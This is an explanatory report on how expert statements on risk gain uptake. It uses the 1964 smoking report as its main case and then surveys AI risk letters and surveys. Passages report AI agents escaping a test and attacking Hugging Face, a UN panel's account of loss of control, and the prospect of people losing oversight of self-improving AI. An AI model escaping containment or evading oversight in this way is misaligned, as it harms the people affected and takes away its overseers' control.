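# How expert consensus statements on AI risk gain uptake by industry and regulators

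## What is an expert consensus statement, and what counts as uptake?

An expert consensus statement is a text in which a group of specialists states a shared judgement, most often that a product, substance or technology can harm people. The standard example is the 1964 report on smoking by an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General, the federal government's senior public-health doctor. Scientists have since issued statements on the ozone layer, acid rain, industrial chemicals and social media, and, since March 2023, a growing number on artificial intelligence (AI). Uptake means a change in public belief, labelling, company conduct or regulation that such a statement helped to cause. Some statements have led to all four kinds of change, while others have had no identifiable effect.

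Statements on AI risk may be called letters, calls, declarations or reports, but these names are a poor guide to their weight. It is more useful to ask who made the statement, whether anyone in authority asked them to, and whether they examined the evidence first.

### Five forms of statement

Organisers of an open letter need no mandate to draft a text, decide who may sign it and invite signatures. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, let anyone sign *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), its call to halt the training of the largest AI models, which has 31,810 signatures. The Center for AI Safety was more selective with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on the danger of human extinction, and verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its list still mixes "AI Scientists" with "Other Notable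 Figures", among them Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI. The organisers' stated aim was to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures take the severest risks seriously. An open letter can do this, but readers have to look elsewhere for the reasons behind the agreement. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* cites a dozen books and papers for its main claim but does not weigh them against one another.

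The number of signatures on a statement mostly reflects how many people it reached. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on AI far more capable than people until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories, the Future of Life Institute almost 65,000, and the institute's website later 134,015. These figures don't show whether the share of experts who agreed had risen or fallen.

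A letter doesn't show how many people read it and declined to sign. A survey of experts can, in principle, correct this, because a researcher draws a sample, asks everyone in it the same questions and counts those who disagree. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The weight of such a result depends on who was sampled and who responded. Respondents also answer individually, without reviewing studies together.

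Governments initiate advisory committees. An official appoints the members and sets the question, and the members read the studies, argue over them and report back, as the smoking committee did in 1964. The official then has to do something with the report, but may only file it.

An intergovernmental assessment is a similar arrangement among many states, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the usual model. The two candidates in AI are the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose secretariat sits partly in the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, and Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, points out that it makes no specific policy recommendations. This is common in such assessments,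 and it makes uptake harder to study because there are no specific recommendations to compare with a government's conduct.

Hazard classification is the most formal of the five. A standing body reviews the evidence on one substance or activity at a time and assigns it to a category on a fixed scale. At the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, working groups of scientists classify chemicals, foods and occupations by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. No official scientific body grades AI models this way. The nearest equivalent is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, but each company applies the rules to its own models. Twelve companies issued or updated a framework in 2025, according to the international report, as cited by Inside Privacy.

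Several AI texts look like expert statements, but their signatories speak in another capacity. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, rival companies with products to sell, backed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its signatories want governments to fund cyber defence and AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Trade unions, faith groups and campaigners back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than 20 countries signed a letter at the United Nations in September 2026 calling on member states to explore an international institution for AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #82*. Governments act on expert advice, so their letter is better read as a possible sign of uptake. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is harder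 to classify because its 1,171 signatories know the technology at first hand but also work for the companies that build it.

Expertise depends on the question, too. A labour economist is an expert on jobs but not on whether an AI system will obey its operators, and the reverse is true of most computer scientists. In the summer of 2026 more than 200 economists and AI specialists, including 16 Nobel laureates in economics, signed a statement on the upheaval that AI may bring to working life, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI带来的最大风险，200位AI专家及经济学家联名警告* (2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, mention an open letter on near-term economic disruption on 21 July, probably the same one.

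### Hazard, risk and the moving frontier

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is how likely and how large that harm is in given conditions. A bottle of bleach is the same hazard on a high shelf as within a toddler's reach, but the risk is greater within reach. IARC classifies hazards by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. It therefore puts processed meat in the same top group as tobacco smoke, although smoking kills far more people.

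Expert statements on AI often blur the distinction between hazard and risk. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk refers to the "risk of extinction" but gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. In the terms used here, it asserts a hazard and states how high a global priority it should be. The International AI Safety Report is more careful on biological weapons. It finds that AI systems can supply laboratory instructions and help with failed procedures, which is the hazard, but leaves it uncertain how much this raises the real-world risk, given the practical obstacles to making a weapon.

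The UN panel came to the distinction through an incident in mid-2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's first thematic report is about this case. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on three factors that together could produce a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The goal and the ability describe a hazard, and the environment is one of the conditions that determine the risk. The Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* explains that by "loss of control" the panel means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system.

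Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse, whereas other models are built for a single job. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute drew its line at GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model; in July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. Unlike asbestos, frontier AI changes while scientists study it, so a committee may publish findings about models that nobody uses any more. This is one source of what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": governments may act wrongly if they act early, or too late if they wait for proof.

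### Four kinds of uptake

Uptake can be a change in public belief, warning labels, company conduct or regulation. Public belief is the easiest of these to measure. In polls, more Americans blamed cigarettes for lung cancer after the Surgeon General's 1964 report than before it. American beer, wine and spirits have carried a warning about drinking in pregnancy since 1989, eight years after the Surgeon General advised pregnant women to abstain. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-destroying gases, said it would stop producing them, days after a NASA-led panel reported a thinning ozone layer. California ended smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1995, two years after the US Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen.

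A statement can achieve one of these and miss the rest. No company announced the six-month pause that the 2023 letter demanded, but the letter may still have changed minds. Requests also differ in how easily an outsider can check whether they were met. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 contains no instruction to anyone in particular. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026. The deadline is firm, but the organisers endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. If governments sign a vague agreement in December 2026, people will be able to argue either that the call succeeded or that it failed.

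### Why influence is hard to prove

The main difficulty in identifying uptake is that a law that follows a report might have passed anyway. Each of the usual kinds of evidence addresses only part of this problem.

Timing is the weakest evidence of uptake because it can rule out a report as the cause of an earlier rule but cannot show that the report caused a later one. Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the same gases, six months before DuPont's announcement, so the report may not have caused it. Several Californian cities had restricted smoking at work before the federal agency published its finding.

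The AI statements of 2026 pose the same puzzle. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The statement came first, but the Hugging Face attack had alarmed both scientists and governments, and may have prompted both events. The announcement also doesn't match the request well. The Center for AI Safety notes that the two countries agreed nothing about slowing down, and President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. On this evidence, the employees' statement may have helped start a conversation, but it did not achieve its aim.

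A citation in a legal text is better evidence, because it proves that the drafters knew the report and found it useful, though they may have used it only to justify a decision they had made on other grounds. The link is much stronger where the law requires regulators to act on an expert finding. California must list as carcinogens substances that IARC has identified as such, and it listed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2017 because IARC had classified it as probably carcinogenic two years before. Federal courts later blocked the warning label that shoppers were meant to see as a result.

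Surveys that repeat one question over the years show that belief changed and roughly when, but not why. The Center for AI Safety's press release of May 2023 mentions a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll was taken before the Center's statement came out, so it can only serve as a baseline. Newspapers can also change what experts said before it reaches the public. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) says that recent break-ins by AI models could be seen as a failure of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, and "can also be seen as" an irresponsible lapse in security. Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) turned this into an outright accusation of negligence. If readers of that article changed their minds, the newspaper's wording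 was part of the reason.

Only a randomised experiment isolates the effect of a message about what experts think. Researchers randomly assign people to read either that message or something else, then compare their answers. Because chance made the groups alike, any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the message. But the result covers only one message and the answers people give soon after reading it, and researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to receive a report. The International AI Safety Report describes a similar gap for AI-written text, which measurably shifts beliefs in experiments, while evidence that it manipulates people at scale remains limited.

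For laws and company decisions, the best evidence is usually the drafts and minutes that show what officials intended before and after they read the experts. These records tend to stay closed for years, longer than most AI statements have existed.

### AI statements, March 2023 to November 2026

The table includes texts by companies, governments and campaigners, and marks them as such in the column for form.

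| Date | Form | Statement and authors | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter | *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, Future of Life Institute | Pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| 30 May 2023 | Open letter | *Statement on AI Risk*, Center for AI Safety | Make reducing extinction risk a global priority |
| 25 October 2023 | Campaigners' letter | *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, Encode Justice and Future of Life Institute | Three US policies on present and future harms |
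| 14 February 2024 | Open letter by public figures | The Elders, Future of Life Institute and co-signatories | Action on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI |
| 22 September 2025 | Open letter | Global Call for AI Red Lines, 300+ prominent figures | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| 22 October 2025 | Open letter | Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until science and public agree |
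| 3 February 2026 | Intergovernmental assessment | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 100+ experts | None; evidence only |
| 24 March 2026 | Campaigners' declaration | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, coalition of organisations | Keep humans in charge of AI |
| 1 July 2026 | Intergovernmental assessment | *Preliminary Report*, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | None specific; warns that safeguards lag behind capabilities |
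| July 2026 | Open letter by company staff | *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees | US support for international tools to pace automated AI development |
| Summer 2026 | Open letter | 200+ economists and AI experts, as 凤凰网 reported | Incentives for AI that assists workers, AI governance, retraining and social protection |
| 27 August 2026 | Companies' letter | OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as Axios reported | A joint surge in cyber defence |
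| 21 September 2026 | Intergovernmental assessment | UN panel's thematic report, as Hindustan Times reported | Safeguards that cover agents and the systems around them |
| September 2026 | Governments' letter | 20+ countries, as the Center for AI Safety reported | Explore an international AI institution |
| 13 October 2026 | Open letter | Nearly 500 scientists by late October, as Infobae reported | Isolate cyber-capable models; create an international body; report containment failures |
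| 7 November 2026 (press report) | Survey of experts | AI researchers, as Sandle reported | None; over half favour slowing or stopping frontier development |

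## How did the 1964 Surgeon General's report change beliefs and cigarette packs?

Before the Surgeon General's committee blamed cigarettes for lung cancer in 1964, the US Public Health Service had done so in 1957 and Britain's Royal College of Physicians in 1962. By the mid-1950s, nine in ten Americans had heard the claim. Even so, US cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963. The earlier statements made much the same finding as the committee but changed very little.

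### Evidence and warnings before 1964

Lung cancer killed fewer than 3,000 Americans in 1930, but 18,000 in 1950 and 41,000 in 1962. Better diagnosis and an ageing population explained some of the rise, but the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health had little doubt that the disease had really become more common.

Researchers used two kinds of study to look for a link between smoking and lung cancer. In retrospective studies, they asked lung cancer patients and similar people without the disease how much they had smoked. By 1964 there were 29 such studies, and in all but one, which covered only women, smokers made up a larger share of the patients than of the comparison group. The method's weakness is that sick people may remember their habits differently from healthy people. In prospective studies, researchers recorded people's habits first and then tracked deaths. The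 American Cancer Society announced results from a large one in June 1954. Among the 180,000 older men in the study, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar men who did not smoke, according to *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Studies of British doctors and US veterans produced similar results.

In June 1954, Gallup found that 90 percent of Americans had heard or read that smoking may cause lung cancer, but only 39 percent thought that it did. Cigarette consumption fell slightly in 1953 and 1954, then rose sharply.

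In July 1957, Surgeon General Leroy Burney stated the Public Health Service's view that "excessive smoking is one of the causative factors in lung cancer". In November 1959, he called smoking the principal factor in the increase of the disease. After almost three years of studying the data, the Royal College of Physicians of London concluded in early 1962 that cigarettes cause lung cancer and bronchitis and probably contribute to coronary heart disease.

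None of this is visible in American opinion. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects Gallup's readings on whether smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer. About 50 percent of Americans said yes around 1 July 1957, days before Burney's first statement, and 47 percent at the end of the year. The figure was 55 percent a few months before his second statement, 50 percent six months after it, and 47 percent in June 1962, soon after the British report. Polls of this size can easily be off by two or three points, so the small falls mean little, but there is no sign of a rise.

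One explanation is that hardly anyone outside medicine read the statements. Burney published his in medical journals and sent them to state health officers and the American Medical Association. He told Congress in 1957 that the Service should not mount a campaign or "put stickers on cigarettes". CDC adds that he presented the statements as the opinions of senior officials, and that they were brief and less certain than the 1964 report. The lower certainty can only be part of the answer, since by 1959 Burney was already naming smoking as the main cause.

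The British report did influence officials in the United States. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* credits it with prompting the Kennedy administration to set up its own inquiry.

### How the Surgeon General chose the committee

In June 1961, four health organisations, including the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association, asked President Kennedy for a commission on tobacco. A year later, Surgeon General Luther Terry announced an expert committee. In July 1962 he met representatives of medical bodies, health charities, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobby. Together they listed more than 150 scientists and doctors as candidates. Each organisation could strike out any name without giving a reason, and the group took particular care to remove people who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry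 picked ten men from the remaining names.

The committee members included pathologists, a surgeon, a chemist, a pharmacologist, an epidemiologist and a statistician, but no psychologist or social scientist. The selection procedure excluded many of the people who knew the subject best and gave the tobacco industry a say in excluding them. But it also made the report much harder to dismiss, because cigarette makers who disputed the science could hardly call the committee a panel of anti-smoking campaigners. *Life* magazine wrote that scientists had made these claims before, but that they now came with greater authority from a group "whose appointments were approved by the tobacco industry". The article is in *Blowing Smoke*, an online exhibition on the report by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society.

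Terry and the organisations also divided the work into two phases. In the first, the committee would assess the size and nature of the hazard, without doing new research or making recommendations. The second, with different experts, was meant to deal with remedies but never fully took place.

The committee's ten members met at the National Library of Medicine, outside Washington, and kept their papers locked up. Terry was nominally their chairman, but he learned the details of their work only when the report was at the printer's. Their independence may have been less secure than this suggests. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) reports that officials abruptly shortened the timetable in May 1963, and that the members threatened to resign together and explain why at a press conference. LeMaistre and Farber sat on the committee and Shopland worked for it as a teenager,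 so all three have a stake in how people remember it, but they also draw on records that its members and staff kept at the time.

### From association to cause

The committee and its staff reviewed more than 7,000 articles with the help of 155 outside consultants. They also invited the major tobacco companies to submit evidence. Subcommittees drafted the conclusions, and the full committee debated and revised them in nine sessions of two to four days each.

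The committee members had three kinds of evidence. Animal experiments had identified seven compounds in tobacco smoke that cause cancer. Autopsies showed abnormal cells in the airways of smokers far more often than in those of non-smokers. Population studies linked smoking to deaths. Nobody had run an experiment that made one group of people smoke for decades and kept another from smoking, which would have been unethical. The industry stressed this gap, which let a sceptic accept every statistic and still argue that something else, such as an inherited trait, caused both the smoking and the cancer.

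The committee conceded that statistics alone cannot prove a cause. Whether an association is causal, it wrote, is "a matter of judgment", and it set out five criteria for making that judgement:

- Consistency: different studies, done by different methods, find the same association.
- Strength: the difference between exposed and unexposed people is large.
- Specificity: the exposure goes with this disease in particular, rather than with illness in general.
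- Temporal relationship: the exposure comes before the disease.
- Coherence: the association fits the other known facts.

The link between smoking and lung cancer easily met most of the five criteria. Almost all the retrospective studies found it, and so did the prospective ones, which recorded smoking before anyone died. Risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after people quit. Deaths from lung cancer had also climbed in the decades after cigarettes became popular. An inherited trait could not explain this rise, because a population's genes do not change so fast, and the committee found no evidence that heredity had played an appreciable part in it. Specificity looks like the weakest criterion, since smokers also died more often of many other diseases, but the committee treated no single criterion as sufficient and judged all five together.

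The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health also chose the word "cause" carefully. Members considered "factor" and "determinant", but settled on "cause" because people generally used it and because it conveys that smoking has a real effect on the body, according to *Criteria for Judgment*, the committee's chapter on its method. None of them meant that smoking was the only cause of lung cancer or that every smoker would get it.

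### The figures and the verdicts

The risk figures come mainly from seven prospective studies that together covered 1,123,000 men. For each disease, the committee divided the number of smokers who had died by the number who would have died at non-smokers' rates, after adjusting for age. It called the result the mortality ratio:

$$\text{mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{observed deaths among smokers}}{\text{expected deaths at non-smokers' rates}}$$

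The studies recorded 1,833 lung cancer deaths among cigarette smokers, 10.8 times the 170.3 expected from non-smokers' death rates. Smokers' death rate from all causes was 68 percent higher than non-smokers'. It was about 40 percent higher for men who smoked fewer than ten cigarettes a day and 120 percent higher for men who smoked forty or more. The committee estimated that an average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely as a non-smoker to develop lung cancer, and a heavy smoker at least twenty times as likely.

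A high mortality ratio does not necessarily mean a large number of deaths. Lung cancer accounted for only 16 percent of the extra deaths among smokers. Coronary artery disease had a ratio of just 1.7 but accounted for 45 percent, because it is so common among smokers and nonsmokers alike. If the committee had ranked diseases by the number of extra deaths, heart disease would have come first.

The 1964 report ranked its findings by the strength of the evidence. It concluded that "cigarette smoking is causally related to lung cancer in men" and that the effect of smoking "far outweighs all other factors". For women, it said only that the data, "though less extensive, point in the same direction", because none of the seven prospective studies had yielded an analysis of women. CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health* lists smoking as "a probable cause" of lung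 cancer in women, which is firmer than the wording in the committee's own summary.

The committee's other conclusions also varied in certainty. It found that smoking was the most important cause of chronic bronchitis, but did not establish that smoking caused emphysema. It called the causal role of smoking in coronary disease "not proven", but thought it more prudent for public health to assume the link was causal than to wait until no doubt remained. This was advice on how to act under uncertainty, although the committee's brief was only to describe the hazard. The committee was too lenient in classing smoking as a habit rather than an addiction.

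### What happened to public belief

Terry released the report on Saturday, 11 January 1964, to limit the effect on the stock market and get coverage in the Sunday papers. About 200 reporters had an hour to read it behind closed doors before they could ask questions. Terry later recalled that it "hit the country like a bombshell".

The usual measure of the report's effect on belief is a pair of Gallup figures, also given by the National Library of Medicine, in which the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rises from 44 percent in 1958 to 78 percent in 1968. Belief did rise, but these figures overstate the increase and are weak evidence of how much the report contributed to it. The 1958 figure was the lowest that Gallup recorded between 1957 and 1964. The 1968 figure is hard to trace, since neither Gallup's table of past results nor the series in Duch and colleagues has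 a reading for that year. For July 1969, Gallup's table gives 70 percent and Duch and colleagues give 67 percent.

Two Gallup polls taken closer to the report are more useful. In July 1963, 53 percent of Americans said that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In March 1964, two months after the report, 62 percent did. The share who denied the link fell from 22 to 17 percent, and the share with no opinion fell from 25 to 21 percent. Each poll questioned more than 1,600 people, so chance alone would rarely produce a nine-point rise in belief. The earlier trend doesn't explain the rise either, because belief had stayed around 50 percent since the summer of 1957.

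The report probably caused most of the nine-point jump, since it is hard to think of another event in those eight months that could have. Belief then rose by only five to eight points in more than five years. The jump was also slightly smaller than the rise between 1954 and 1957, when the share who accepted the link went from about 40 to 50 percent and the public had only news of the studies to go on.

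Many of the people who now accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer were not very sure of it. In a 1966 Harris poll, 40 percent called smoking a major cause of lung cancer and 27 percent a minor one, while a third thought that science had not yet settled the matter. In a Public Health Service survey that year, more than 60 percent of smokers agreed that the link was "not yet proved" because it was "only based on statistics". The committee had spent a chapter answering this objection, but the industry kept it alive with a long campaign to spread doubt.

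Most doctors who quit smoking did so before the report came out, since the share who smoked had already fallen from 60 percent in 1949 to 30 percent by 1964, according to CDC. They had read the studies or seen the effects in their patients. Still, 36 percent of Oregon doctors said in 1965 that they had changed their smoking because of the report.

Lay readers may have responded to the Surgeon General's authority more than to the science. In Harvard Health's *Surgeon General's 1964 report* (2014), a doctor who was a medical student at the time recalls that his mother, a longtime smoker, was unmoved by the science but impressed that the country's "top doctor" was telling people like her to stop. She eventually did. One family's memory is weak evidence, but it fits the polls, which show a visible effect from Terry's televised statement but none from Burney's obscure ones.

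Between 1959 and 1964, the body issuing the statement gained standing, the evidence accumulated, the reasoning became explicit and the publicity grew greatly. Because these changed together, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

### From "remedial action" to a warning label

The committee judged smoking serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action" but did not say what the action should be. Because the second phase never got going, politicians, regulators and the tobacco industry decided that, with no expert body doing so.

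The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, was the first to act. It had been trying to curb health claims in cigarette advertisements since the 1940s, with limited powers. By April 1962 it had also asked the Public Health Service for technical guidance on labelling and advertising tobacco, and Terry gave that request as one of his reasons for wanting a committee. The Commission was already interested in labels but needed an authoritative finding to base them on. A week after the report came out, it proposed compulsory warnings. In June 1964 it issued a rule that would have required packs and advertisements to state that smoking is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Because the Commission had asked for guidance beforehand and acted so soon after the report, this is the clearest case of the report influencing a regulator.

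The rule never took effect. Congress replaced it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a milder warning on packs, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." This wording dropped the rule's references to cancer and death, and it used "may be" even though the committee had found that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Act also barred the Commission from issuing new regulations on cigarette advertising for four years. Observers at the time thought the industry had accepted the label in exchange for this freedom, and later historians argue that the industry's allies in government helped keep both the law and the wording weak.

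Public opinion would probably have allowed something stronger. A January 1965 Harris poll, cited by the Marist Poll, found 62 percent of Americans in favour of warning labels and 29 percent against. But many officials took a narrow view of their role. Anthony Celebrezze, the secretary for health, had said in 1962 that it was not the federal government's job to tell citizens to stop smoking. Federal health officials rejected proposals to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco because they thought the proposals were impractical and unacceptable to the public. A label suited this outlook because it informed smokers and left the decision to them.

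If the report had listed remedies, the Commission's supporters might have had something to hold Congress to. The list might also have ended the committee's unanimity, or allowed the industry to attack the report as political. The record doesn't settle whether such a list would have led to a stronger law. Congress did turn a precise finding about cause into a vague caution, and it had no expert recommendation to override in doing so.

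The Act required a yearly report to Congress on the health effects of smoking. This later worked against the industry, because the government had to keep reviewing the evidence and publishing what it found.

The ban on broadcast advertising came about less directly. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, petitioned the broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, under the Fairness Doctrine. This policy required stations that aired one side of a controversial issue to give time to the other. Banzhaf argued that cigarette advertisements were one side of such an issue, and he won. The three big networks broadcast 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968. Congress then passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which took cigarette advertisements off radio and television in 1971. From 1970 the warning on packs was also issued in the Surgeon General's name, so smokers now read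 it as an official judgement. The committee's finding contributed to these changes, but so did a lawsuit, several years of further evidence and a new mood in Congress, so the report had less influence on the ban than on the Commission's rule.

### The short dip and the long decline in smoking

Cigarette consumption fell by 15 percent in the three months after the report. The shock then wore off, and consumption fell by only 5 percent for the whole of 1964, as the health economist Kenneth Warner writes in his foreword to the book by LeMaistre and colleagues. It did not fall further in 1965 or 1966. While the anti-smoking messages were on the air, it fell each year from 1967 to 1970, dropping from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. When the broadcast ban removed the advertisements, stations no longer had to carry the messages that answered them, and consumption rose for a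 while. Since 1973 it has fallen every year for which CDC had figures.

The earlier trend can't explain the fall of 1964, because consumption had risen every year since 1950 except 1953 and 1954. It grew about 1.6 percent a year on average, from 3,522 cigarettes per adult in 1950 to a peak of 4,345 in 1963. At that pace, Americans would have smoked roughly 4,870 cigarettes per adult in 1970, and the actual figure was 18 percent lower. This calculation is crude, because growth would probably have slowed anyway with nearly half of all adults already smoking, and the broadcast messages account for some of the gap.

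Warner made a more careful estimate in 1977, using a regression to predict how much Americans would have smoked without the campaign against cigarettes. He found that single events such as the 1964 report cut consumption by 4 to 5 percent in the year they happened, but that these effects soon faded. He estimated that without the campaign as a whole, consumption in 1975 would have been 20 to 30 percent higher.

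It is less clear how many people quit. Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, a Gallup analysis, notes that the share of adults who smoked stayed between 40 and 45 percent from 1944 to 1972 and fell steadily only after that. If so, the early drop in consumption came mostly from smokers who cut down. But Gallup's table has no figures between 1957 and 1969, so it would not show people who quit in the spring of 1964 and were smoking again by the end of the year.

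Blizzard suggests that restrictions on marketing and on smoking in public places reduced smoking more than education about its dangers did. The timing supports him, because the share of smokers began its long fall soon after the broadcast ban, eight years after the report. But the committee and the yearly reports that followed it also contributed to the restrictions, by helping to persuade lawmakers that smoking kills. Warner's 20 to 30 percent combines all these effects, and his method can't separate the changes the committee began from those that would have happened without it.

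## How much do experts agree about AI risk?

Most AI researchers think that advanced AI could do serious harm and that preventing it deserves more work. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon dangerous systems will arrive and whether to slow their development. Most people who sign a letter on AI never discuss it with the other signatories, whereas the ten members of the 1964 smoking committee debated their conclusions together before publishing them. Outsiders therefore have to infer how far AI experts agree from papers, surveys and lists of names.

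### Counting papers, answers and signatures

The best-known measure of agreement among climate scientists is a count of their papers. John Cook and colleagues (2013) read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming from 1991 to 2011. In two-thirds of them, the scientists took no position on whether people are causing it. In 97 percent of the rest, they said that people are. The method works because thousands of researchers have studied the same claim and a reader can usually tell which side a paper supports. AI researchers rarely write such papers. Most report a new technique or a test score, and the disputed catastrophe, if it comes, lies in the future. A count would also leave out whatever company researchers know but don't publish.

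A survey of a defined population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a certain year, also reaches people who have never written about risk. Its weakness is that people who don't reply may think differently from those who do.

A signature list doesn't show what share of experts agree, because it isn't drawn from a defined population. In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, according to dpa-AFX. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in a single year, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Even if all the signatories were among those researchers, which is unlikely because some specialise in cybersecurity, they would make up just over 2 percent.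 The other 98 percent may disagree with the letter, may never have seen it or may not like signing things. The total also depends on when it was counted. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* (2026) reported over 200 signatories on the first day.

### What the signatories agreed to

Researchers who signed the March 2023 pause letter had to agree that a pause would help, that it should last at least six months and that it should apply to models stronger than GPT-4. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed, but the letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* (2025).

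Two months later, the Center for AI Safety asked for much less. Its statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable dangers. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a short text would open up discussion.

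An unusually broad group signed the short statement. It included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI; and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but no leaders from Meta did, as the Center for AI Safety itself pointed out.

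People can agree that preventing extinction deserves priority and still disagree about almost everything else, including how likely it is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites both figures. A researcher could sign with an estimate far below Yampolskiy's, since even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be a good reason to make preventing it a priority. Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could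 Kill Humans* (2026).

People who sign the same statement can interpret it differently, even when its demand is firm. Russell, who backed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, said that the ban it calls for was not one "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Similarly, many who signed the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* don't want a pause, according to a policy specialist who talked to them and was quoted by Fortune (2026). Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence also include Prince Harry and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, whose support is not evidence of scientific opinion.

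Company heads were much less willing to endorse binding rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed the extinction statement, and Musk had signed the pause letter, but none of the three signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*). Some of their colleagues did, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

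*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., September 2026) is more informative than any of these lists because it gives reasons for its warning that AI could compress years of its own progress into months or less. The argument starts from Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Only a few thousand people now work on frontier AI research, but companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Those systems would help build better successors, which would speed up the work again.

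InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that researchers see three dangers in a possible "intelligence explosion". New capabilities could arrive faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight of AI research and then of the systems, and one company or state could turn a small lead into a decisive one. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and accept that limits on computer hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent this.

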